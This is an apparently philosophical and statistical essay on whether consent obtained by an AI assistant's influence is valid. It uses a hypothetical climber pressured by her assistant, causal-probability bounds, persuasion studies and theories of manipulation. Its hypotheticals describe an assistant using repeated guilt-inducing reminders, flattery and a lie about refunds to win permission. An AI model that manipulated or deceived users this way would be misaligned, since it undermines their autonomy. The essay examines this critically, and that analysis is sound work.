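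Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast a person changes, but their formula limits how far she is from the baseline at each moment. In the example, the gap from the inactive system grows by 8 points a week and exceeds the limit in week 4 only because the weekly increases add up. A sudden push of 19 points in the last week, just before the assistant asked again, would satisfy both limits. Because a person consents at a particular moment, pressure just before that moment matters most, and a measure designed for slow change can miss it.

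Averages can hide influence too. If a system makes someone equally likely to become much keener or much warier, her expected preference may not change. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect the change because it compares whole distributions. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance, the limits and the baseline open, and acknowledge that setting them involves values as well as facts.

### How the baseline settles the verdict

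Suppose researchers ask people like the woman, with similar plans and savings, for the same permission. The figures below are again invented. For simplicity, the group's rate of agreement serves as the woman's own chance of agreeing, although one person's chance is much harder to estimate. Her agreement passes if her chance of agreeing in the baseline is above 50%.

| Baseline | Answer in the baseline | Result |
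|---|---|---|
| Before first use | She refused | Discount the agreement |
| A month with no assistant | 40% agree | Discount the agreement |
| A human adviser | 55% agree | The agreement passes |
| The facts alone | 60% agree | The agreement passes |

A trusted default could fall on either side, depending on which default the researchers chose.

Two people could accept every figure in this table and still disagree about the woman's consent, because they disagree about what the assistant was entitled to do. Someone who compares her with a month of no assistant treats any influence it had on her decision as illegitimate, even if it only told her the truth. Someone who uses the facts baseline accepts that the assistant may inform her, and someone who uses the adviser baseline accepts that it may also argue for a decision. More data would make the percentages more accurate, but choosing a baseline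 is partly a moral judgment.

For the woman, the facts baseline seems the easiest to defend if someone other than the assistant selects the facts. It allows for the duty to inform her, and it doesn't give the assistant the trust that people place in an independent adviser. But 60% is weak when so much is at stake and the system gains from her answer, so one might reasonably require a chance of at least two in three. Her agreement would then fail against every baseline in the table.

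Whoever chooses the baseline should do so before seeing the figures, because a developer who chose afterwards would pick one that its system passes. The woman could also choose the baseline herself when she installs the assistant, for instance by saying that she wants it to argue with her about risk as a guide would. The conversations could not yet have affected that choice, though even this starting point may not be neutral.

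If the woman's agreement had to pass every baseline as a precaution, the result would depend on the strictest one. In her case that is her refusal on the first day, and nothing she learned afterwards could outweigh it. Carroll and colleagues (2022) also hedged between baselines, but they added together scores based on current, initial and natural preferences, so a good score on one could make up for a bad score on another.

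## Estimating what the person would have said

The woman spent the month with her assistant, so nobody can observe what she would have said after a month without it. Her refusal on the first day is only a clue, because she might have changed her mind without the assistant. Anyone who applies the counterfactual test has to estimate her answer, usually from what other people did.

### What a randomised comparison shows

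Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people with plans and savings like hers. They randomly assign 1,000 to use the assistant for a month and the other 1,000 to go without it, then ask everyone for the same permission. Suppose 700 of the people who used the assistant agree, compared with 400 of those who did not.

Because people were given the assistant at random, the two groups should be similar in every other way, including their taste for risk. The experiment therefore shows that the assistant raised the rate of agreement by about 30 percentage points, give or take 4 for chance differences between the groups. Comparing people who had installed the assistant themselves with people who hadn't would be much less reliable, because cautious people might be more likely to install it.

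But the experiment doesn't show which of the 700 agreed because of the assistant. Some would have agreed anyway, and the discounting rule lets their agreement stand. Each person answered in only one of the two situations, and the same totals could come from very different groups of people:

| How people would answer | Fewest persuaded | Most persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with or without the assistant | 400 | 100 |
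| Agree only with the assistant | 300 | 600 |
| Agree only without the assistant | 0 | 300 |
| Refuse with or without the assistant | 300 | 0 |

In both columns, 700 people agree when the assistant is involved and 400 agree without it. In one, the assistant persuaded 300 people and dissuaded nobody. In the other, it persuaded 600 and dissuaded 300 who would otherwise have agreed. A larger experiment would not show which column is correct, because it would only measure the same two totals more precisely.

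### The probability of necessity

The discounting rule depends on the probability of necessity, the chance that someone who agreed under an influence would have refused without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how much an experiment can reveal about this number. Let p be the share of people who agree with the assistant, and q the share who agree without it. Let b be the share who would agree only with the assistant, and c the share who would agree only without it. People who agree either way add equally to p and q, so:

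> p − q = b − c

Since c can't be negative, b is at least p − q. Everyone counted in b agrees with the assistant and refuses without it, so b can't be larger than p or larger than 1 − q. The probability of necessity, PN, is b divided by p, which gives:

> max(0, p − q) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the lower bound is 0.3/0.7, about 43%, and the upper bound is 0.6/0.7, about 86%. So if 700 of 1,000 people agreed, between 300 and 600 of them would have refused without the assistant. Tian and Pearl prove that these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions or data.

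The earlier comparison of baselines treated the group's rate of 40% as the woman's own chance of agreeing without the assistant. But her agreement after using it is also evidence about that chance. If all we know is that she is one of the 700, her chance of agreeing without the assistant lies between 14% and 57%. If the test requires more than 50%, we can't tell from the experiment whether she meets it.

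If the assistant turns nobody against agreeing, c is zero and the probability of necessity is exactly 3/7, about 43%. The woman would have had a 57% chance of agreeing anyway, which is enough if the threshold is 50% but not if the stakes call for two in three.

Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. Epidemiologists often assume that a harmful exposure protects nobody. The assumption is less plausible for conversations, since a month of reminders could easily put off a climber who had been about to agree. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which researchers told a chatbot either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views and showed no sign of raising it, so a system can fail to push people in the direction its designers chose.

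Courts use the same arithmetic. According to Tian and Pearl, judges have often held a product responsible for an illness if exposure more than doubles the rate of it. When the rate exactly doubles, the lower bound on the probability that the product caused a given case is 50%, so any larger increase makes it more likely than not that the product was the cause. In the example, the assistant multiplied the rate of agreement by only 1.75. A court using the doubling rule would reject the claim that the assistant caused a particular person's agreement, although the probability that it did could be as high as 86%.

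### Narrowing the range

More information about the people in the experiment can help. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, derives narrower bounds by using other things that researchers have measured about each person. Suppose the researchers in the example had asked everyone for the permission once before the month began, and half of each group had refused:

| First answer | Agree with the assistant | Agree without it | Probability of necessity |
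|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 450 of 500 | 350 of 500 | 22–33% |
| Refused | 250 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 80–100% |
| Everyone | 700 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 43–57% |

The totals are the same as before, but the upper bound for everyone falls from 86% to 57%. The woman refused on the first day, so she belongs with the people for whom the figure is at least 80%. Her agreement now clearly fails when compared with a month without the assistant. Researchers must take such measurements before the assistant can affect them. They also can't keep dividing people into smaller groups forever, because once they have also separated people by age, savings and climbing experience, there may be hardly anyone left who resembles her.

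An estimate can also combine an experiment with records of what people choose on their own. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who take the drug die, against 14 of every 1,000 who don't, so the drug looks almost harmless. Outside the trial, where half of patients choose to take the drug, 2 of every 1,000 who take it die, against 28 of every 1,000 who don't.

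If none of these 2,000 patients had taken the drug, the trial's death rate implies that 28 would have died. But 28 of those who avoided it did die, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug therefore killed both users who died, and the probability of necessity is 100%. The trial alone gives a lower bound of only 12.5%.

Tian and Pearl constructed these figures to make the point, and real data would seldom give so clear an answer. The method still suits the woman's case because she chose to install her assistant, and people who choose to do so may respond to it differently from people who are assigned it by researchers. Even partial knowledge of how the causes are related can also help, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

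### How far systems and interfaces change answers

The design of the page on which people agree has some of the largest effects. Dark patterns are interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, manipulate them or make it hard for them to express what they want. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested them by offering people identity-theft protection. Strahilevitz describes the participants as large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census. They believed their own money was at stake, though the researchers charged no one and told them so afterwards.

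The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* reports that aggressive designs made people roughly four times as likely to subscribe. If the rate quadruples, at least three quarters of the people who subscribed under the aggressive design would have refused under the plain one. So someone judging the woman's agreement should look at the screen on which she gave it before examining a month of conversation.

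The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covers conversations about several kinds of decision. Participants in Britain, the United States and India rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after either reading one-sided cards or exchanging at least five messages with a chatbot. Some chatbots had instructions to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear, while the others had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

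The next table compares these less aggressive chatbots with the cards. The last column shows the results of Tian and Pearl's formula for the paper's counts, without accounting for sampling error.

| Outcome | Chatbot | Cards | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the investment promoted | 62% | 35% | 44–100% |
| Put a bonus into their chosen investment plan | 60% | 52% | 13–80% |
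| Signed a petition for the side promoted | 39% | 34% | 13–100% |
| Became much firmer in preferring a supplement | 50% | 58% | 0–85% |

In the supplement task, 300 of 600 people became much firmer in their preference after talking to the chatbot, compared with 315 of 546 who read the cards. Taken at face value, these figures imply that at least 8% of people would have become much firmer with the cards but not with the chatbot, so monotonicity fails here. The reviews on the supplement cards may have been unusually appealing. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable about supplements than about the other subjects.

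The chatbots changed opinions more easily than actions. Giving permission is more like signing a petition or investing a bonus than moving an opinion slider, so studies of opinion may overstate how many agreements a system causes. However, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour. Results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, so a developer can't safely apply a rate from one population to another.

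On policy questions, instructing the chatbot to manipulate people raised the share of its replies that used a manipulative technique from 9% to 30%, but people changed their views about as often as they did without the instructions. Counting the manipulative remarks in the woman's transcripts would therefore be a poor way to estimate what she would have said without them.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide figures for a human baseline. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, they compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and champion debaters. The debaters, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI was also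 more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. At least 29% of the people AI converted would have stayed opposed if they had talked to a human from even the most successful group instead. But these humans were trying to persuade them, so they are a poor substitute for an impartial adviser.

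AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, written at human speed, and much of the advantage seems to come from how many claims AI can make. *Just the Facts* (2026) likewise found that a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much when it only supplied facts and counterarguments as when it tried to persuade.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. This is a reason to ask the woman again after a few weeks in which the assistant does not discuss her plans. If she then refuses, her earlier agreement may have depended on recent pressure, but if she agrees again, that may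 only be because the influence lasted.

Few experiments last as long as the woman's month. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

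The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36, equivalent to 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

This is somewhat reassuring about slow, hidden persuasion, but the woman's assistant kept raising her past decisions unprompted and then asked for an answer. It was also discussing her own life, and had a month of her remarks to draw on. Her case combines features of both treatments, and the experiment doesn't show what the combination would do.

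Even experienced professionals don't always notice how much an AI system has influenced their choices. *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* ("AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions"), an article on the news site Obozrevatel, describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave 50 professional analysts an AI agent to help with a statistical task. At four points the analysts chose between two defensible methods, and a coin toss decided which one the agent favoured. They chose the agent's method 86% of the time. At least 84% of those matching choices would have been different if the coin had fallen the other way.

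Afterwards, 52% of the analysts considered the final recommendation mostly their own, but the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others. The 84% is higher than a comparison with a neutral baseline would give, because Anthropic deliberately made the agents more opinionated than usual and the comparison is with an agent arguing for the opposite method.

### Answers that change without persuasion

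People also give different answers to the same question when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as the years of life a transplant would add and how much the patient used to drink. Six cases came up twice in every session, with the layout changed so that people would not remember them. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, gave an answer other than their usual one 6–20% of the time.

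They wavered more on cases they found difficult. Deciding about strangers' kidneys is unlike deciding about one's own climbing, but the woman's decision was also hard because she had to weigh safety against much of what she enjoyed.

A literal reading of the counterfactual test has a problem with people who waver. Suppose everyone has an 80% chance of agreeing on any given day, whether or not the assistant is involved. A fifth of the people who agreed would have refused on another day, so the test would discount their agreement even though the assistant had not influenced it. The test should instead compare a person's chance of agreeing when the assistant is involved with her chance when it isn't. Tian and Pearl's analysis assumes that a person's response stays fixed, which is more plausible for a patient's reaction to a drug than for a difficult decision.

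In a randomised experiment, wavering affects both groups, so it does not create a false difference between their average rates. But it makes the exact figure of 43% harder to defend, because monotonicity assumes that nobody who refused after using the assistant would have agreed without it. Some people would have, because they would have answered on a different day.

A system can also exploit a person's wavering by asking repeatedly, without changing her mind. If she has an independent 20% chance of agreeing each time, a system that asks on five different days has a 67% chance of getting at least one yes. If it stops at the first yes and treats it as permission, it has obtained consent from someone who would usually refuse. The baseline should therefore include only one request, and whoever judges the agreement should know how many times the system asked.

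### Asking another model

A developer might instead have a separate AI model predict the woman's answer from what she said and did before the first conversation. Unlike an experiment, this would produce an estimate for her in particular.

Keswani and colleagues tested how well simple models could predict people's choices about kidneys. Error rates were 5–16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers and ways of deciding were least stable than for the most stable people. Predictions for the least stable people also tended to get worse over time. A small language model trained on everyone's answers made more mistakes than models trained on one person's answers. Current AI models are far more capable, but no model can reliably predict an answer that changes from day to day. Predictions would be most useful for people who could decide either way, but those people are also the hardest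 to predict.

Even a fairly accurate model would make many mistakes about individuals. Suppose that 400 of the 700 people who agreed would have agreed anyway, and the other 300 would not. A model that is right about 80% of each group would correctly reject the agreement of 240 of the 300 people the assistant had swayed, but accept that of the other 60. It would also wrongly reject the agreement of 80 of the 400.

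A model could also simulate the woman going through a month without the assistant, but a simulated person may not behave like a real one. When DeepMind's researchers replaced their participants with simulated ones, the chatbot instructed to manipulate used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of its replies, compared with 30.3% with real people. They think this is probably because simulated and real participants behave differently in conversation.

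The records that a model learns from can also skew its predictions. If they include anything from the month of conversation, the model may predict what the woman would say after being influenced, when the aim is to estimate what she would have said without that influence. But if the records stop at the first day, they may contain very little about how she weighs risk, and nothing about an avalanche that happened two weeks later. The assistant's developer wants her permission to stand, so it would also have a reason to choose a model that tends to predict agreement.

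An independent checker could test the model on people who don't use the assistant. The model would predict each person's answer in advance, and the checker would compare the predictions with what people say. Of the people the model gives a 40% chance of agreeing, about 40% should agree. The checker should look separately at people who refused at first, because a model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about people like the woman.

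## Cases the counterfactual test gets wrong

Even if someone knew for certain what the woman would have said without the assistant's influence, the counterfactual test would still give some wrong verdicts. It rejects some agreements that seem valid and accepts some that a system obtained by lying or pressure.

### A true fact that decides the answer

In another version of the case, the assistant never praises the woman or brings up her regrets. In the third week it notices an odd pattern in the heart readings from her watch and suggests that she see a doctor. A cardiologist finds a disorder that makes hard climbing dangerous, and she agrees to let the assistant block her winter trips. If the assistant had been inactive for the month, she would not have known about the disorder and would have refused. With that baseline, the rule discounts her agreement.

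This seems wrong because she changed her mind for a good reason. The rule also makes the validity of her consent depend on luck. If a routine check-up would have found the disorder that month, she would have agreed in the baseline too, and her consent would count. The rule therefore penalises a system most when it tells people something they would not have learned elsewhere.

In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, Mandava and Millum (2013) distinguish ways of getting people to join medical trials. They define persuasion as honestly presenting relevant facts, or showing someone how an action serves reasons he already has. For example, Elizabeth gets Miguel to join her on a ten-mile run by pointing out that his marathon is only a month away. He would not have gone otherwise, but she has respected his autonomy. Mandava and Millum also say that causing someone to act doesn't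 make the action unfree. A man who washes a car because its owner offers him twenty dollars still chooses freely.

The best reply is to use the plain facts as the baseline, so that her agreement passes the test. But this baseline would still discount an agreement she gave in return for a cheaper subscription, which could be as valid as the car wash, so the baseline must also include the offer. Her past regrets are also true, and reminding her once of a badly planned trip might be fair persuasion, but a reminder every evening could work by making her anxious or ashamed. Someone has to decide which of these belong in the baseline, and can't do so just by checking whether they are true.

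### Manipulation that may leave consent valid

Mandava and Millum think that even some manipulated consent is valid. They describe three kinds of manipulation:

- deceiving someone about facts relevant to the decision;
- getting someone to act on a desire that he would reject, on reflection, as a reason;
- wrongfully changing someone's situation so that the desired choice becomes the reasonable one, as when a man invites a friend to an expensive restaurant and "forgets" his wallet.

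All three disrespect autonomy, but in their view only deception makes consent invalid.

In a vaccine trial in the Gambia, some mothers said that seeing other mothers join had influenced them to enrol their children. Mandava and Millum imagine researchers exploiting this by asking the keenest mothers to speak first at information sessions. A mother who enrolled her child only because of this tactic would fail the counterfactual test. Mandava and Millum hold that her consent could still be valid, since the researchers told her what she needed to know, she understood it, and she could reasonably have refused. The tactic would still wrong her, so researchers could justify it only if the trial were valuable enough and they had no better way to run it.

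By this reasoning, the woman's agreement after a month of praise and reminders could also be valid. But the argument depends on a demanding standard. Mandava and Millum ask whether manipulation controls people in the way coercion does, and they think coercion invalidates consent when the victim has no reasonable alternative. Pressure that leaves her free to refuse will never meet that standard, however effective it is.

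Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, is inclined to drop this requirement for threats. He thinks a threat invalidates consent if it moved the person to consent and she has a legitimate complaint about how it changed her incentives. The second condition matters because some pressure is legitimate. In one of his examples, a customer says he will stop coming to a struggling club, costing it $1,000 in profit, unless the owner lets him into the VIP area. In another version, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost the club the same amount. The owner gives in both times and would have refused without the threat. Only the first consent is valid, because the customer may take his business elsewhere but may not slander the club.

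### A lie to someone who would have agreed anyway

The test can also be too lenient. Suppose the assistant tells the woman that she will get her deposits back whenever it cancels a trip, although it has information showing that she won't. She had never thought about deposits and would have agreed if nobody had mentioned them, so her agreement passes the test when compared with a month without the assistant. But she would have refused if she had known the truth.

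Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, asks what the person would have done if she had known the truth. He argues that consent to sex is invalid when the other person lies about a deal breaker, a feature that makes someone unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. He compares this to a man who lets a friend dye his hair chestnut brown, not knowing that the friend has brought pink dye. The man has permitted only brown. A deal breaker may seem trivial to other people, but Dougherty thinks each person decides what matters to her.

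The same question can also show that consent is valid even though it depended on a lie. In another of Dougherty's examples, someone pretends to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation, which eventually leads to sex. Without the lie, they might never have spoken. The stranger's consent is still valid if learning that the compliment was insincere would not have changed their mind when they were deciding whether to have sex.

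If the facts are the baseline, the rule comes close to Dougherty's question, and the woman's agreement fails because the assistant lied about deposits. But suppose she is so worried about her safety that she would have agreed even if she had known she would lose the money. Her agreement then passes whichever question we ask, even though the assistant lied to get it.

Mandava and Millum consider an even less effective lie, told to someone who already knows the truth from another source. They say the liar still breaches the duty to disclose relevant information, which they list among the conditions for valid consent. The discounting rule can leave such lies to those ordinary conditions, which an agreement must also meet. But this means accepting that a developer can't justify a lie by proving that the woman would have agreed anyway.

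### The dispute over deal breakers

Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, agree with Dougherty that lies about deal breakers invalidate consent but reject his explanation. Dougherty argues that people give up only the rights they intend to, so their consent doesn't cover an act with any feature they would object to. This has odd results when nobody has lied. For example, Courtney lets Candace store antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that her consent is invalid, though he thinks Candace's ignorance excuses her.

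Bromwich and Millum object that, under the counterfactual test, two people on a first date would have to question each other at length in case either had an unknown deal breaker. People who regretted an experience could often say that they had never validly consented to it. And if someone later stopped minding about a deal breaker, her earlier consent would become valid, which would bring back the idea of subsequent consent.

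They argue instead that a lie invalidates consent when it gives the liar control over the decision. The liar must hide a fact that would have made the person refuse, and must have reason to think it would. Candace could not use a fact she didn't know to control Courtney's decision, so Courtney's consent is valid. An assistant that has seen the woman's bank balance and a month of her messages has plenty of evidence about what would make her refuse, so it is easier to show that a lie about deposits controlled her answer.

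Manson (2017) argues in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex* that only strong deal breakers invalidate consent. A deal breaker is weak if the person might easily have agreed even knowing the truth. For example, a woman who prefers younger men might learn an attractive man's real age and decide that she doesn't mind. The deal breaker is strong for a devout believer who would rather die than have sex with someone outside her religion. Bromwich and Millum reply that telling a deceived person she might easily not have cared doesn't help her, because she did care and the lie worked. They seem right that her consent was invalid, though some lies may still be worse than others, as the discussion note *Consent and Deception* maintains.

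Another problem with asking what someone would have said if she had known the truth is that the answer can depend on how much of the truth she learns. Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, describe Janet, who would never knowingly have sex with a registered Republican. Ted is one, but only because he lives in an overwhelmingly Republican state and wants to vote for the most liberal candidate in the party's primary. If Janet learned only that he was registered as a Republican, she would refuse, but if she also learned why, she would agree. Using the facts as a baseline has the same weakness, because even someone with no stake in Janet's answer could change it by telling her one fact and leaving out the next.

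Tilton and Ichikawa avoid the problem by asking what the person actually agreed to. In one of their cases, Evelyn agrees to sex with a condom and Bryson secretly removes it. She isn't bothered when she finds out afterwards, and she would have agreed if he had asked. Tilton and Ichikawa hold that he still violated her consent, because she never agreed to sex without a condom. Social convention determines much of what an agreement covers when people don't spell it out. Agreeing to sex normally covers sex with a partner who only pretended to like one's daughter's paintings, but it doesn't cover removing the condom.

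Similarly, if the woman lets the assistant block "risky plans" and it cancels a visit to her sister because the roads are icy, it may have gone beyond what she agreed to, even if she would have approved. Conventions for such permissions are still new, so the exact wording of the request matters a lot. But this approach doesn't catch every problem. Tilton and Ichikawa accept that a patient's consent is plausibly invalid if the surgeon lied about whether he needed the operation, even though he agreed to that exact operation. The approach can also miss pressure, which can affect whether she agrees without changing what she agrees to.

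The accounts ask different questions about the woman's agreement:

| Account | Question |
|---|---|
| The discounting rule | Would she have agreed without the assistant's influence? |
| Dougherty on deception | Would she have agreed if she had known the truth about the act when she said yes? |
| Bromwich and Millum | Did the assistant hide a fact that would have made her refuse, with reason to think it would? |
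| Manson | How easily might she have agreed even if she had known the truth? |
| Tilton and Ichikawa | Is what the assistant did the thing she agreed to? |

### A second manipulator

The hardest case for the rule involves no lying. Suppose the woman's insurer, which wants to pay for fewer mountain rescues, has programmed its own chatbot to frighten her into giving the permission if she hasn't done so by day 25. The assistant's praise and reminders persuade her on day 24, so the insurer's chatbot never contacts her. Without the assistant, she would have given the same answer a few days later, so her agreement passes the counterfactual test.

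But the assistant's pressure changed her mind, and the insurer's plan doesn't excuse it. If both systems had pressed her at once, and either alone would have been enough, both companies would have passed the test by citing the other's pressure.

In a contrasting case of Dougherty's, you decide to let your sister stay in your spare room, and a villain then threatens you with a penalty if you change your mind. Your consent can still be valid, because the threat made no difference to your decision. You would have agreed without the villain, just as the woman would have agreed without the assistant, so the counterfactual test treats the two cases alike. But the assistant's pressure alone produced the woman's consent, whereas the villain's threat played no part in yours. It matters here whether an influence actually produced the answer, which it can do even if the person would have given the same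 answer without it.

One way to repair the rule is to remove everyone's wrongful influence from the baseline. In that baseline the woman would have refused, so the rule would discount her agreement. But this creates a new problem when someone other than the system has wronged her.

### The threat and the bodyguard

Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, imagines a man who hires a bodyguard after learning that a thug is going to beat him up. The man's agreement with the bodyguard is valid, and the bodyguard may keep the fee. If the thug had demanded the money for himself, the man's agreement to pay would have been invalid. The same kind of wrongful threat would have caused both agreements, so consent is not invalid merely because a wrong caused it.

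Enoch explains the difference by saying that people always consent to one thing rather than another. The man agrees to pay rather than go unprotected, but he never agrees to pay rather than live without the threat. Which comparison matters depends on what he is entitled to, and from whom. He is entitled to be free of the thug's threats, so if he sues the thug for the bodyguard's fee, the thug can't reply that the man consented to pay it. The bodyguard did not owe him a life without the threat, and may treat it as a background fact, like a natural disaster. If the bodyguard is working with the thug, the consent is invalid.

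Suppose criminals try to empty the woman's bank account, and she lets the assistant hold back suspicious payments. Her permission is valid, even though she would never have given it without the criminals. A rule that removed everyone's wrongful influence from the baseline would discount her permission. The original rule correctly counts it, because that rule removes only the assistant's influence.

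A narrower repair is to keep other people's influence in the baseline as it actually was. The criminals did attack her account, so the baseline includes the attack. The insurer's chatbot never contacted her, so it doesn't contact her in the baseline either, and the agreement that the assistant obtained by pressure now fails the test. This repair still doesn't help when both systems did press her, but lawyers have other tests for causes that were each enough on their own.

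Threats from other people can sometimes invalidate consent too. In another of Dougherty's cases, a bully will smash a woman's glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her. Asking is enough to save the glasses, so a stranger who knows about the threat would wrong her by pinching her. By contrast, if the bully will smash her vase unless a bystander breaks her teapot, her request that he break it is valid consent. She really wants him to do it, given a threat that neither of them can prevent.

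An AI system could face the first kind of case. Suppose the climber's partner threatens to leave unless she switches on the permission, but will never check whether the assistant uses it. If the assistant has access to messages that reveal this, it should not cancel anything, even though its own influence had nothing to do with her answer.

### What a failed test can establish

Dependence on the system's influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for consent to be invalid. A person's consent can be invalid even if she would have given it without the system, as when a second manipulator was ready to act, and it can be valid even if she would not have, as in the diagnosis case. The discounting rule works only when the baseline already includes the influences the system was entitled to use, and the test provides no way to identify them.

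A failed test is still a reason to look more closely at how the system got the woman's consent. The reason is stronger if she would have refused even after hearing the plain facts, because something besides those facts then moved her, perhaps a fair offer or a month of pressure. The developer has the records of the conversations and gains from her agreement, so it is reasonable to expect the developer to show what changed her mind. Someone then has to judge whether that influence was acceptable, for instance by asking whether it bypassed her reasoning.

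## Testing whether the influence bypassed the person's reasoning

The bypassing test concerns how the assistant changed the woman's answer, whereas the counterfactual test concerns only whether it did. She had a good reason to agree if she did so because she learned of a heart disorder. But something seems to have gone wrong if she agreed because a month of reminders had left her too ashamed to trust her own judgement, even if every reminder was true. Many philosophers would say that the reminders bypassed her reasoning, but they disagree about what that means.

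### What bypassing could mean

On the strictest view, an influence bypasses reasoning only if it produces behaviour without any deliberation. The usual examples are hypnosis, conditioning and subliminal advertising, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation notes that people greatly exaggerate how well these work. A chatbot's influence would hardly ever meet this standard, because people read its messages and think about them.

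Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, instead define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts someone's power to decide. Their later paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that online manipulators exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. The woman could see that the assistant kept mentioning her regrets, but she may not have realised that this was changing her answer. Other philosophers require only that the manipulator's intentions be hidden.

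Joseph Raz's account is broader. He holds that manipulation leaves a person's options unchanged but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". On this view, the woman could think about the permission for weeks and still be manipulated, if something other than reasons was affecting her deliberation.

Some recent writers ask instead whether the influence made the person respond less well to reasons. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo says manipulators exploit someone's ability to act on reasons to make her use it badly. She might do something she has no good reason to do, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. On Renzo's account, the assistant could have manipulated the woman even if giving up winter climbing was sensible.

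### Too strict or too loose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, revised in 2026, argues that defining manipulation as bypassing reason, read strictly, leaves out guilt trips and nagging. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows exactly what is happening and can think about it clearly. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) gives the example of a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. His strategy depends on their reasoning, since they have to infer that he shares their values.

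Requiring the influence to be hidden doesn't solve this problem. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that house buyers may know why an estate agent has filled a kitchen with the smell of fresh cookies. He also worries that if influence had to be hidden to count as manipulation, exposing it would end the manipulation, and people might expect users to protect themselves by getting better at spotting it.

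If the definition covers every non-rational influence, it condemns too much. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may influence smokers without telling them anything new, but they are not obviously manipulative. Dressing well for a job interview would also count, since one smart outfit is little evidence of what someone is usually like. We could avoid this by treating emotions as part of reason, but then we would have to decide which emotional appeals are acceptable, which is close to what we needed the definition for.

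Klenk adds two kinds of influence that bypass conscious deliberation without being manipulative. One is testimony, which people often accept because they trust the source. The other is influence that triggers a useful heuristic, or mental shortcut, such as choosing the option one recognises. This objection is especially important for AI assistants, since the woman probably took most of what her assistant told her about avalanches on trust, and a test that disallowed such trust would discount many well-informed agreements.

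A better test for these cases is whether the influence made her respond less well to reasons. An accurate figure helps her decide even if she accepts it on trust, while a guilt trip makes her give an old mistake more weight than she thinks it deserves. But the Stanford entry raises the question of which reasons matter, since moral, prudential and other reasons can conflict. For consent, the standard should be the woman's own values, including how much she values climbing, because consent protects her control over her plans. If the standard were what is objectively good for her, a developer who thought winter climbing foolish could present almost any pressure to stop as help with her reasoning.

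Nagging still passes this test, because if the woman agrees just to get a quiet evening, she is responding sensibly to a real nuisance. But the assistant created that nuisance, so the better objection is that it put illegitimate pressure on her. Someone judging consent can consider that pressure under the requirement that agreement be voluntary, without stretching the meaning of "bypassing".

Manipulation may also occur without bad reasoning or pressure. In another of Gorin's examples, Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques considers them carefully, accepts them and kills himself, as James intended. Gorin concludes that people can manipulate others using only good reasons or sound arguments.

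James acts terribly, but an ulterior motive doesn't always invalidate consent. Suppose the assistant gave the woman a full and honest case for the permission only because it would score better if she agreed. She could still judge the case for herself, and her agreement seems valid. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. A definition that covers every manipulator might therefore discount too many agreements.

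### Faulty mental states

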